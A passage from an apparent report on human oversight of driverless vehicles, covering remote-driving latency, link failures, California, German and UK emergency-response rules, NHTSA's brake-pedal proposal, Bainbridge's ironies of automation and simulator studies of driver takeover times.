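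Remote driving is useful when a vehicle cannot act on remote advice. If a van's ADS has failed, for example, a remote driver may still be able to move the van to the kerb. This requires the cameras, steering, brakes and data link to work without the failed part. If the failed part is a main computer that runs all of them, someone would still need to go out to the van.

### What delay costs

A remote driver always sees the past. The distance the vehicle covers while the picture is on its way is

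distance = speed × delay

At 10 mph (16 km/h), a 0.3-second delay means the vehicle is 1.3 metres farther along the road than it appears on the screen. At 65 mph (105 km/h), the gap is 8.7 metres, about two car lengths.

That covers only the trip from the camera to the screen. If a child steps into the road, the operator also has to notice and press the brake, and the command has to travel back to the vehicle. The table assumes one second for the reaction, 0.2 seconds for the return trip and braking at 4 m/s², the target limit for an automatic stop under the UN rules.

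| Stage | Time | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 1.3 m | 8.7 m |
| Operator reacts | 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 29.1 m |
| Command reaches the vehicle | 0.2 s | 0.9 m | 5.8 m |
| Vehicle brakes to a stop | 1.1 s at 10 mph, 7.3 s at 65 mph | 2.5 m | 105.5 m |
| Total | | 9.2 m | 149.1 m |

A driver in the seat with the same reaction time would stop in 7.0 metres at 10 mph and 134.6 metres at 65 mph, so the data link adds 2.2 metres and 14.5 metres respectively. The delay accounts for a larger share of the stopping distance at 10 mph. The case for a low limit is that the whole stop takes 9 metres, about the length of two parked cars, and that a collision at 10 mph involves about a fortieth of the energy of one at 65 mph.

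Delay affects steering more than braking because a driver constantly makes small corrections, each of which depends on seeing the result of the last. If a vehicle is pointing two degrees off course at 65 mph, it will drift about 1.5 metres sideways in the 1.5 seconds before a remote correction takes effect, which is enough to leave its lane. At 10 mph it will drift 23 centimetres. The operator may also overcorrect, because the delayed video still shows the car off course after the first correction. The operator then turns the wheel further, and the vehicle begins to weave.

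People can learn to allow for a steady delay of 0.3 seconds, but a delay that varies between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds is much harder to drive with. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for the company's American centres. A median doesn't show how much the delay varies, so this figure would not be enough to show that remote driving was safe. Delay matters less for Waymo's assistants, because the ADS handles the immediate reactions itself. When a stationary car is waiting ten seconds for an answer, an extra half-second makes little difference.

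### When the link degrades or fails

A vehicle that uses only remote assistance can keep driving when it loses the link, because it drives itself. But it can't get help, and its operator can't stop it remotely. A cautiously designed vehicle might finish its current manoeuvre, avoid difficult junctions and park at the next safe place if the link didn't return. Stopping immediately would be simpler but would create a hazard whenever the vehicle lost the link in a tunnel.

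If the link fails during remote driving, nobody is driving. The vehicle needs to detect this quickly, so the control desk can send it a short message many times a second, even when the operator isn't changing anything. If the messages stop for longer than a set limit, the vehicle returns control to its ADS or brakes to a halt. With a limit of half a second, it would travel 2.2 metres at 10 mph before reacting and 14.5 metres at 65 mph. A much shorter limit would make it brake for every brief interruption in the mobile network, even with traffic close behind.

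A link can also get worse without failing. The formula for delay then gives a speed limit:

maximum speed = acceptable distance ÷ delay

If designers let the vehicle travel up to 1.5 metres before the picture reaches the operator, its top speed with a 0.3-second delay is 5 metres per second, or 11 mph. If the delay rises to 0.6 seconds, the vehicle should slow to less than 6 mph.

Delayed commands are another danger. If an operator presses the accelerator just as the link freezes, the command could arrive several seconds later, when somebody is standing in front of the vehicle. Each command should therefore carry a timestamp so that the vehicle can discard late ones. When the link comes back, the vehicle should remain stopped until the operator has seen a current picture and given a new command.

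California leaves most of these choices to the manufacturer. For a driverless testing permit, a company must certify that it continuously monitors the vehicle and the link and has a redundant communications network. It must also describe what the vehicle can do if the link fails or degrades, and which staff handle a vehicle that stops as a result. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the same requirements for commercial service. Neither set of rules fixes a maximum delay or specifies how the vehicle must behave, but manufacturers must report their average and maximum delays in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe.

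As with backup steering, a second network helps only if it doesn't fail together with the first. A power cut that shuts down two phone companies' masts would disconnect every van in the area, and once service returned, the vans might all send requests for help at the same time.

### At the roadside

During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. A police officer, rather than Waymo's remote staff, got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The officer could do this because Waymo's cars have a steering wheel and pedals.

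Getting into a stopped driverless car is complicated because it may be about to move. Before driving, pushing or towing the car, an officer needs to find out which mode it is in, switch off autonomous mode and confirm that it is off. California requires every company that runs driverless vehicles to publish a first responder interaction plan with instructions for each of these steps. The plan must also explain how to disconnect the electrical power, find out whether passengers are aboard and contact the remote staff.

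People can also make a vehicle stop without access to its controls. An officer can raise a hand, which works if the software recognises the gesture. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly overview. Neither method would have helped the ambulance in Austin, because the car had already stopped and needed to move.

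A delivery van with no cab leaves responders with fewer options. They can phone the operator, call a tow truck or push the van if its brakes and transmission allow it.

### California's 2026 rules

When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. One call was on hold for 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Every car could contact remote staff over a data link, but the staff were overwhelmed because the problem affected the whole fleet at once.

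The DMV began revising its rules in 2024 and adopted the new ones on 28 April 2026. The main emergency provisions took effect on 1 July and apply to driverless vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) when fully loaded, including robotaxis and most small delivery vans.

The company must keep a dedicated telephone line open to emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads, and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that connects an officer standing beside it to a person within 30 seconds. In both cases, the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. The remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

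The 30-second limit covers how long a caller waits for a person, and the rules set no deadline for moving the vehicle. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that the DMV relies on companies to certify their own compliance and does not regularly collect data on how quickly staff answer. Such data would be most useful for a day like 20 December, when the wait was more than a hundred times the new limit.

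Officials can also clear an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the place by its address, junction or coordinates and states how long the order will last. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This deadline covers only sending the instruction, so a car inside the area may take longer to leave. At 25 mph, a car travels 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one well outside the area when the official sends the message could still drive into it before the instruction arrives.

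An agency may not be able to use this system immediately. After it gives notice that it wants to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to begin.

### What counts as an override system

Under California's regulation, if a driverless vehicle has a manual override system, the company must let police and firefighters use it to immobilise or move the vehicle in an emergency, and must train them to do so. The regulation does not require companies to install one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements, which readers could easily take to mean that every driverless vehicle in the state must have one.

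The regulation's definitions don't include "override system" either. The underlying statute, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, comes closest to defining it. It refers to an override system in the vehicle "that allows someone physically present to move the vehicle". It also refers to older provisions under which an operator can switch off the autonomous technology and take control with the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. A robotaxi with ordinary controls fits this description, but a button that only stops the vehicle apparently does not, since the person has to be able to move it.

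| Driverless vehicle | Must it have an override system? | Must responders get access to one that exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with a steering wheel, below 10,001 pounds | No | Yes |
| Delivery van with no cab, below 10,001 pounds | No | Yes, but it may have none |
| Goods lorry of 10,001 pounds or more | No | No, under section 38751 |

Heavy lorries are also exempt from the voice device requirement, but their operators must still answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and obey geofencing messages. An officer dealing with a stranded lorry may therefore have to find a phone number before reaching anyone. The statute allows the DMV to write further rules for these vehicles, and the DMV already requires a plan for how each lorry will behave at inspections and respond to officers' directions.

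The right of access to an override may be useless to an officer dealing with a delivery van that has no cab. The officer depends entirely on the remote staff, who need a working link to the van. If the link fails while the van is blocking a fire station, the 30-second rule doesn't help much, and the best remaining option is probably a tow truck.

### A stricter law from 2028

A later bill, SB 1246, tried to close this gap. *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis for a June hearing, describes a version that would have required a manual override in every driverless commercial vehicle, so that emergency officials and tow operators could disable the vehicle, put it in neutral and push it away. The committee noted that Waymo's cars already had such a system, while Zoox's purpose-built vehicles had no steering wheel to serve as one. It also warned that federal law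 might bar states from setting their own vehicle design requirements. The law firm Covington raises the same doubt about the voice device that California already requires.

The requirement seems to have softened as the bill advanced. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, manufacturers could provide an alternative to a manual override. When the bill went to the governor, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary from the sponsor's office, described vehicles that people could disable "manually or remotely". A van with no cab could presumably comply with only a remote switch, so responders would still depend on the van's remote connection.

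The June version would also have required at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis. The committee cited Bogg and Birrell's finding that people supervised five vehicles best and could cope with nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage and mistook normal driving for trouble. However, Bogg and Birrell studied people who watched vehicles continuously. An assistant who responds only when a vehicle requests help could probably serve more vehicles on an ordinary day, though not during a citywide power cut. The industry's trade association asked legislators to see how the 30-second rule worked before setting a ratio.

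Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Companies will have to notify local governments of systemwide failures and provide "local incident technicians", who go to the scene and help responders with crashes and obstructions. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold an American licence. Engadget reports that local authorities can penalise a company whose vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency.

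A technician can climb into a car or hitch it to a truck, which can't be done over a data link, but has to travel to the vehicle first. In June, the committee objected to fixed arrival deadlines because a technician may have to cross a congested city, and the congestion will be worst when stranded vehicles are causing it.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's Road Traffic Act places specific duties on an individual. Since 2021, it has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, provided that each has a Technical Supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, because the vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring.

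Suppose a broken-down bus blocks the lane and the only way round it is across a solid line. Because continuing would break a traffic rule, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition. It then sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

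The supervisor must also deactivate the ADS without delay when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact any passengers and take steps to protect traffic. German law is also more definite than California's about the link, requiring the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition by itself if the connection breaks or an intruder gains access to it.

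The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" for any vehicle that travels with nobody responsible for driving it. This organisation has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight.

In the example of the broken-down bus, the British operator would have to make sure that somebody dealt with the problem, but the Act doesn't set out the exchange between person and vehicle as German law does. It leaves the detailed licensing requirements to regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The British approach makes it harder for a company to blame one employee for a failure caused by understaffing. German law sets out the employee's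 tasks more clearly, although it also requires the vehicle's keeper to ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's duties.

Both countries distinguish this work from remote driving. Under the British Act, a vehicle doesn't count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can immediately intervene in the driving. A company therefore couldn't get a weak ADS approved by having someone at a desk ready to take over the driving.

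Germany began a five-year trial of remote driving on public roads in December 2025, under a separate regulation that treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver. Britain has no equivalent scheme. The Law Commission of England and Wales found in 2023 that no law expressly required a driver to be inside the vehicle, which left the legal position unclear. It recommended banning remote driving from abroad because British authorities would struggle to prosecute a driver in another country after a crash.

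## When a human override makes a vehicle safer, and when it does not

A human override can prevent crashes, but it can also cause them, because the person stepping in can be wrong too. Lawmakers in California, Germany and Britain have all assumed that a self-driving vehicle is safer when somebody can step in, which is often but not always true.

### Why a person might catch what the system misses

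The main argument for an override is that people and software fail in different ways, so each can catch the other's mistakes. Software doesn't get tired or drunk, and its cameras cover every direction at once. But it can stop for an obstacle that doesn't exist or ignore a police officer's signals, as the vans in Xi'an and Henan apparently did. If the software misses one hazard in 10,000, and an attentive driver would miss one in 100 of those, only one hazard in a million gets past both.

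A person may also know something that no sensor on the vehicle can detect. A driver who hears on the radio that a lorry has shed its load round the next bend can slow down before the load is in view of the cameras.

A human override can also help when the driving software is at fault. Software that has misread the road may not detect the error, in which case it won't request help and a person has to stop the vehicle. An override for this purpose should depend as little as possible on the part that has failed. In most conventional cars, for example, pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid towards the brakes whatever the driving software is doing.

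### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on a human backup, writing about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, yet leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

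Both get harder as the automation improves. Physical skills fade without practice, particularly the timing and size of each movement. When experienced plant operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent months only watching may perform like a beginner, and a driver in the same position may weave after taking the wheel. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the driver needs more skill than usual but may have less.

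Operators also need to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Under Regulation 157, a driver looking up from a book may have only ten seconds before the car begins to stop.

Citing Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel has much the same weakness, because a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention to the road.

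Good automation can even hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a tyre is slowly losing air and the car pulls to the right, the system may steer slightly left, then hand over when it can no longer compensate. The driver, who has had no warning of the fault, takes over a car that is already hard to control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously for this reason.

The supervisor may also be unable to tell whether the machine is wrong. A computer can consider more information than a person, and do it faster, so the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If a car brakes for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen, the braking looks like a mistake, and the driver may press the accelerator. Some people also prefer to be in control. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process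 to manual.

Bainbridge's argument does not fully apply to cars. Someone who uses automation only on motorways still drives in town, so their skills should fade less than those of a plant operator who never touches the controls. But a driver may have only seconds to act, while a plant operator has minutes. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

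For slower failures, she recommended regular practice, either with the real controls for a short period in each shift or on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they need human help so rarely. A company with a remote operations centre can pay for that training, but most private drivers will probably never practise a takeover. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) later used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persist.

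### A simple model of benefit and harm

An override makes a vehicle safer when the harm that correct interventions prevent exceeds the harm that mistaken ones cause. Over a given distance, that means:

system errors × share caught > needless interventions × share that cause harm

This version assumes that every uncaught system error and every harmful intervention does the same amount of damage.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes one error per 100,000 km that would cause harm if uncaught, and its driver catches half of these errors. The driver also intervenes needlessly once per 10,000 km, and 1% of those interventions cause harm. Over a million kilometres, the driver catches five of the system's ten errors and makes 100 needless interventions, one of which causes harm. The override prevents five harms and causes one, so it makes the vehicle considerably safer.

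If engineers improve the system until it makes a tenth as many errors, and the driver behaves as before, the override prevents only 0.5 harms per million kilometres but still causes 1. The table gives two more invented cases.

| Case, per million km | System errors | Harms prevented | Harms caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, driver catches 50% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Better system, driver catches 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
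| Better system, bored driver catches 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Better system, override harder to trigger, driver catches 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With the override in place, the better system lowers total harm from 6 to 1.5 per million kilometres, but without the override it would cause only 1. If the driver's behaviour stays the same, the override stops reducing total harm once the system makes fewer than two errors per million kilometres.

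Bainbridge's argument implies that this gets worse, because a driver who almost never sees an error will probably catch a smaller share of errors, as in the third row.

In the fourth row, the designers have raised the steering threshold or required a long press of the off button. Needless interventions fall by 90%, but the driver misses a few more real errors because the override is slower to use. The override is worthwhile again, which is a reason to try redesigning a bad override before removing it.

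The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal harm. If the better system's remaining errors were three times as harmful as a mistaken intervention, the override in the second row would prevent 1.5 units of harm and cause one. Deciding whether a real car should have an override would require measuring all these quantities. Of these, takeover experiments come closest to measuring the share of errors caught.

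### What the model leaves out

The model uses a single figure for the share of errors that a person catches, but that share depends on why the system failed. Fog can hide a cyclist from both the cameras and the driver, and then the one-in-a-million figure above is far too optimistic. As the software improves, the share will fall if engineers first fix the errors that any driver would have spotted, but it could rise if the remaining errors mostly involve hand signals and other things that people understand easily.

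Errors can also happen at the same time and overwhelm the remote staff, as they did during San Francisco's power cut. An average over millions of ordinary kilometres is a poor measure of how useful an override would be on such a day.

The model is based on a rate of mistakes per kilometre, so it doesn't apply to malicious control. An attacker who can send commands to a vehicle acts deliberately and might reach a whole fleet.

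A passenger may need a stop command even when the car is driving perfectly. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), a set of proposed principles for the ride-hailing industry, gives the examples of a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers and a collapsing bridge. Better driving software doesn't make these emergencies less likely. Pressing a stop button also takes no driving skill, so much of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to it. It can still do harm if the car stops on a level crossing, which is a reason to give the car some choice of where to stop.

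Finally, the value of an override can depend on who uses it. A passenger may be a child, drunk or asleep, so giving passengers an override could easily do more harm than good. The same override could still be valuable to a police officer standing beside a stationary robotaxi, who usually knows why it has to move.

### The American proposal to drop the brake pedal

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will drive. The current rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, dates from 1995 and requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

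When Google asked how federal standards applied to its self-driving car, NHTSA (2016) replied that it was reasonable for the standards' drafters to assume a vehicle would have a steering wheel, an accelerator, a brake pedal and a human driver. In 2022 the agency updated 13 crash protection standards and added a definition of "manually operated driving controls". According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, that definition is central to the proposed changes because each new exception applies only to vehicles without such controls.

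The brake pedal matters because it is the only main driving control that federal standards expressly require. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, says in Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) that the standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly. Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era*, however, describes steering wheels as still required. Cannon (2026) reports in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* that the agency has also confirmed that no standard requires an accelerator pedal.

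A US Department of Transportation proposal would let makers of vehicles with no manual controls leave out the brake pedal and the parking brake control. Onboard systems would have to apply the brakes, so a maker could not rely on someone outside the vehicle to send the braking signal. Cars with manual controls would keep the pedal. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* notes that this includes Waymo's current fleet, which gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

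NHTSA's proposed update to the brake standards would keep the required stopping distances the same. Testers currently measure them from the moment force is applied to the brake pedal. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in a car without a pedal they would measure from the moment the ADS sends its electronic brake command. A car could therefore pass the test and still fail to brake for a child, because the test begins only once the ADS has sent that command. NHTSA acknowledges this limit and is working on separate standards for how an ADS drives.

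### NHTSA's reasoning and its critics

Morrison gives NHTSA's design argument in TTNews' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis*, saying it "doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a vehicle that no human will drive. NHTSA's safety argument is that a passenger might use the controls, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated driving system.

In the model's terms, NHTSA expects passengers to intervene needlessly too often and to catch too few errors. That is plausible, because a passenger has no duty to watch the road. But NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* gives no figure for either. Waymo could probably supply some evidence, since its passengers have ridden in cars with working pedals for years.

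The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers and enforce vehicle law, is more worried about emergencies. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), AAMVA asks NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and first responders, and to give them priority in an emergency. AAMVA agrees that remote commands should not be the only way to apply the brakes.

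This objection has some merit. A brake pedal could stop a moving car or help control one that people are pushing. But a brake pedal alone would not have helped the officer in Austin who had to drive a Waymo out of an ambulance's way. That also takes a steering wheel and an accelerator, and federal standards apparently require neither. To let responders do more, NHTSA would have to add a requirement, such as a locked panel with controls for moving the vehicle at walking pace.

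The parking brake may matter more at the roadside. Under the proposal, it must still hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes and stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a loss of power doesn't release it. This is sensible on a hill, but if a van with no cab loses power in front of a fire station, the brake may keep people from pushing it away unless the maker has provided a way to release it.

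Nobody rides in such a van, so NHTSA's concern about passengers doesn't apply, and a pedal would be useless while the van is moving. The van needs a working remote stop and some way to move it by hand.

Other critics object mainly to the order of NHTSA's rulemaking. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of American transport unions, wants the agency to withdraw the proposal and set minimum safety standards for automated vehicles first. The federation's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) cites NHTSA's July letter about driverless cars blocking ambulances and entering emergency scenes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told Axios that it doesn't oppose removing outdated rules but also wants safety benchmarks first.

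NHTSA could answer that a brake pedal is a poor substitute for those benchmarks, since it doesn't stop an empty robotaxi from driving into an emergency scene. But the critics have a point about timing, because the agency withdrew its plan for AV STEP on the same day it proposed the change. Under that voluntary programme, companies would have reported on their vehicles in return for possible exemptions. According to Crowell, the agency expected few companies to join.

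### How a passenger would ask the car to stop

A passenger in a car with no pedal would presumably press a button or use a touchscreen to stop it, but the proposal does not require either. In a footnote, NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should tell a vehicle to stop or how the ADS should respond. Sidley reports that the agency will rely for now on its power to act against safety defects, and later on the planned performance standards.

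NHTSA does expect passengers to have a way to tell the vehicle to stop, according to a passage cited by an agency spokesperson in Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. The passage says the method would probably vary by manufacturer. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* warned about that kind of variation in 2019 and expressed hope that companies would agree on common principles so that passengers would not be confused.

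A stop button that only sends a request to the automated driving system (ADS) may fail if the ADS has malfunctioned. A button wired to a separate brake controller would still work in that case, but it would also make it easier for a mischievous passenger to stop the car somewhere dangerous. One compromise is for the ADS to choose a safe place to stop, with the separate controller braking if the ADS doesn't respond within a few seconds. NHTSA has left the matter open, so manufacturers can try such designs but can also choose a weaker one.

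NHTSA is more cautious about warning lights. Some companies told the agency that brake warnings need only reach the ADS. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* reports that the agency tentatively disagreed and proposed making the warning visible from every seat, so that passengers can decide whether to use the vehicle. If the warning came on mid-journey, however, passengers would have no federally guaranteed way to get out.

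### Where the proposal stands

NHTSA published the proposal on 26 June 2026 and extended the comment deadline from 27 July to 26 August. It had apparently not issued a final rule by early December, so the 1995 standard still applied. In November the agency was also taking comments on a proposal to relax the requirements for manual turn-signal and hazard-light controls, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. That proposal would allow, but not require, cyan lamps showing that an ADS is driving, which could help an officer work out what mode a stopped car is in.

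For now, a company that wants to sell or commercially run a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, received one on 30 July. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. In its application, which NHTSA (2026) published in March, Zoox asked for the exemption to include the brake standard.

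An exemption gives NHTSA some control over how the vehicles operate. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes permissions that start with limits, such as a small area or low speed, and that the agency can later widen or change. If the brake rule and its companion rules become final, companies may no longer need exemptions, and the agency would presumably lose the conditions attached to them. The planned performance standards could replace that control, but there could be a gap if the brake rule comes first. Morrison told Bloomberg News that officials aim to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

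## Simulator and test-track experiments on takeover

A human override can prevent a crash only if the driver catches the system's error in time. Researchers usually study this in driving simulators because it would be too dangerous to surprise a distracted driver with a wrecked car on a real motorway. They measure how long drivers need to take over and how well they drive afterwards.

### The standard experiment

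In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers gave participants a visual task on a tablet to keep their eyes off the road, and told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if it needed help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel.

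Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. The researchers timed each takeover until the driver turned the wheel more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, because smaller inputs may be accidental. For comparison, 17 other employees drove the same route manually, without a warning.

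The researchers analysed 28 of the automated drives. Drivers given five seconds' warning took over after 2.1 seconds on average, while those given seven took 2.9. The slower group still had more time left, 4.1 seconds instead of 2.9. At 120 km/h, they would need to brake at about 4.1 m/s² to stop short of the wreck, while the faster group would need about 5.7 m/s².

Both groups drove more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Peak acceleration, which combines braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 m/s² with the five-second budget, against 2.9 for manual drivers in the same situation. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

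The groups were small and mostly young, with 13 to 15 drivers using automation and five to eight driving manually for each time budget. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The time budget was also a hard limit, unlike the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

### Takeovers without an emergency

Many takeovers happen for routine reasons, such as a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume driving when nothing was wrong and they had no deadline. Beforehand, the drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system.

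Drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, a report in the engineering magazine Eureka. At the simulated speed of 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

The 25.7-second takeover doesn't show that anyone needs that long in an emergency, because a driver with no reason to hurry can sensibly fold the newspaper, adjust the seat and look around before taking the wheel. The danger is that a driver might not realise a request is urgent and respond just as calmly. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

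### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual drivers' times must have varied even more than these averages.

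The table shows how much the average takeover time changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the others the same.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |
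| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton had already seen this in 25 earlier studies, where takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. A long takeover time is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. A designer could shorten it by making every request feel like an emergency, but drivers would probably take over less well.

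A visual signal works poorly on its own, probably because someone looking at a tablet can easily miss it. Holding the tablet adds further delay because the driver has to put it down. Both effects shrink to about half a second in Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, which estimates the influence of several conditions together. At 130 km/h, a car still travels 18 metres in half a second. Gold and colleagues had found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and one in the centre console, possibly because they had too few participants to detect one.

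Age had no consistent effect. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously and taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

Practice shortens the published average takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. A driver facing a first real takeover request would probably be slower.

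### Why the average hides the slowest drivers

Most drivers take over in about two or three seconds, but a minority take much longer. These unusually slow takeovers are the most dangerous, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how often they happen.

Several of the experiments found takeover times averaging roughly three seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. If these times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 260 would not have touched the controls after seven seconds. The figure rises to about one in 47 under a log-normal curve with the same average and spread, which has a longer tail of slow responses and is closer to what researchers observe. After ten seconds, it would be about one in 370 under the log-normal curve and fewer than one in 600,000 under the bell curve.

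Drivers also need time to complete the manoeuvre after they touch the controls. If steering round a wreck takes three seconds, a seven-second time budget leaves four seconds to take over. In this example, one driver in five needs longer than that and would be too late.

Published averages can also leave out the worst cases, because a participant who never reacts before the collision has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with slower averages varied more, so the average gives some information about the slow drivers. But they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because a rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause a crash.

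### How long the time budget should be

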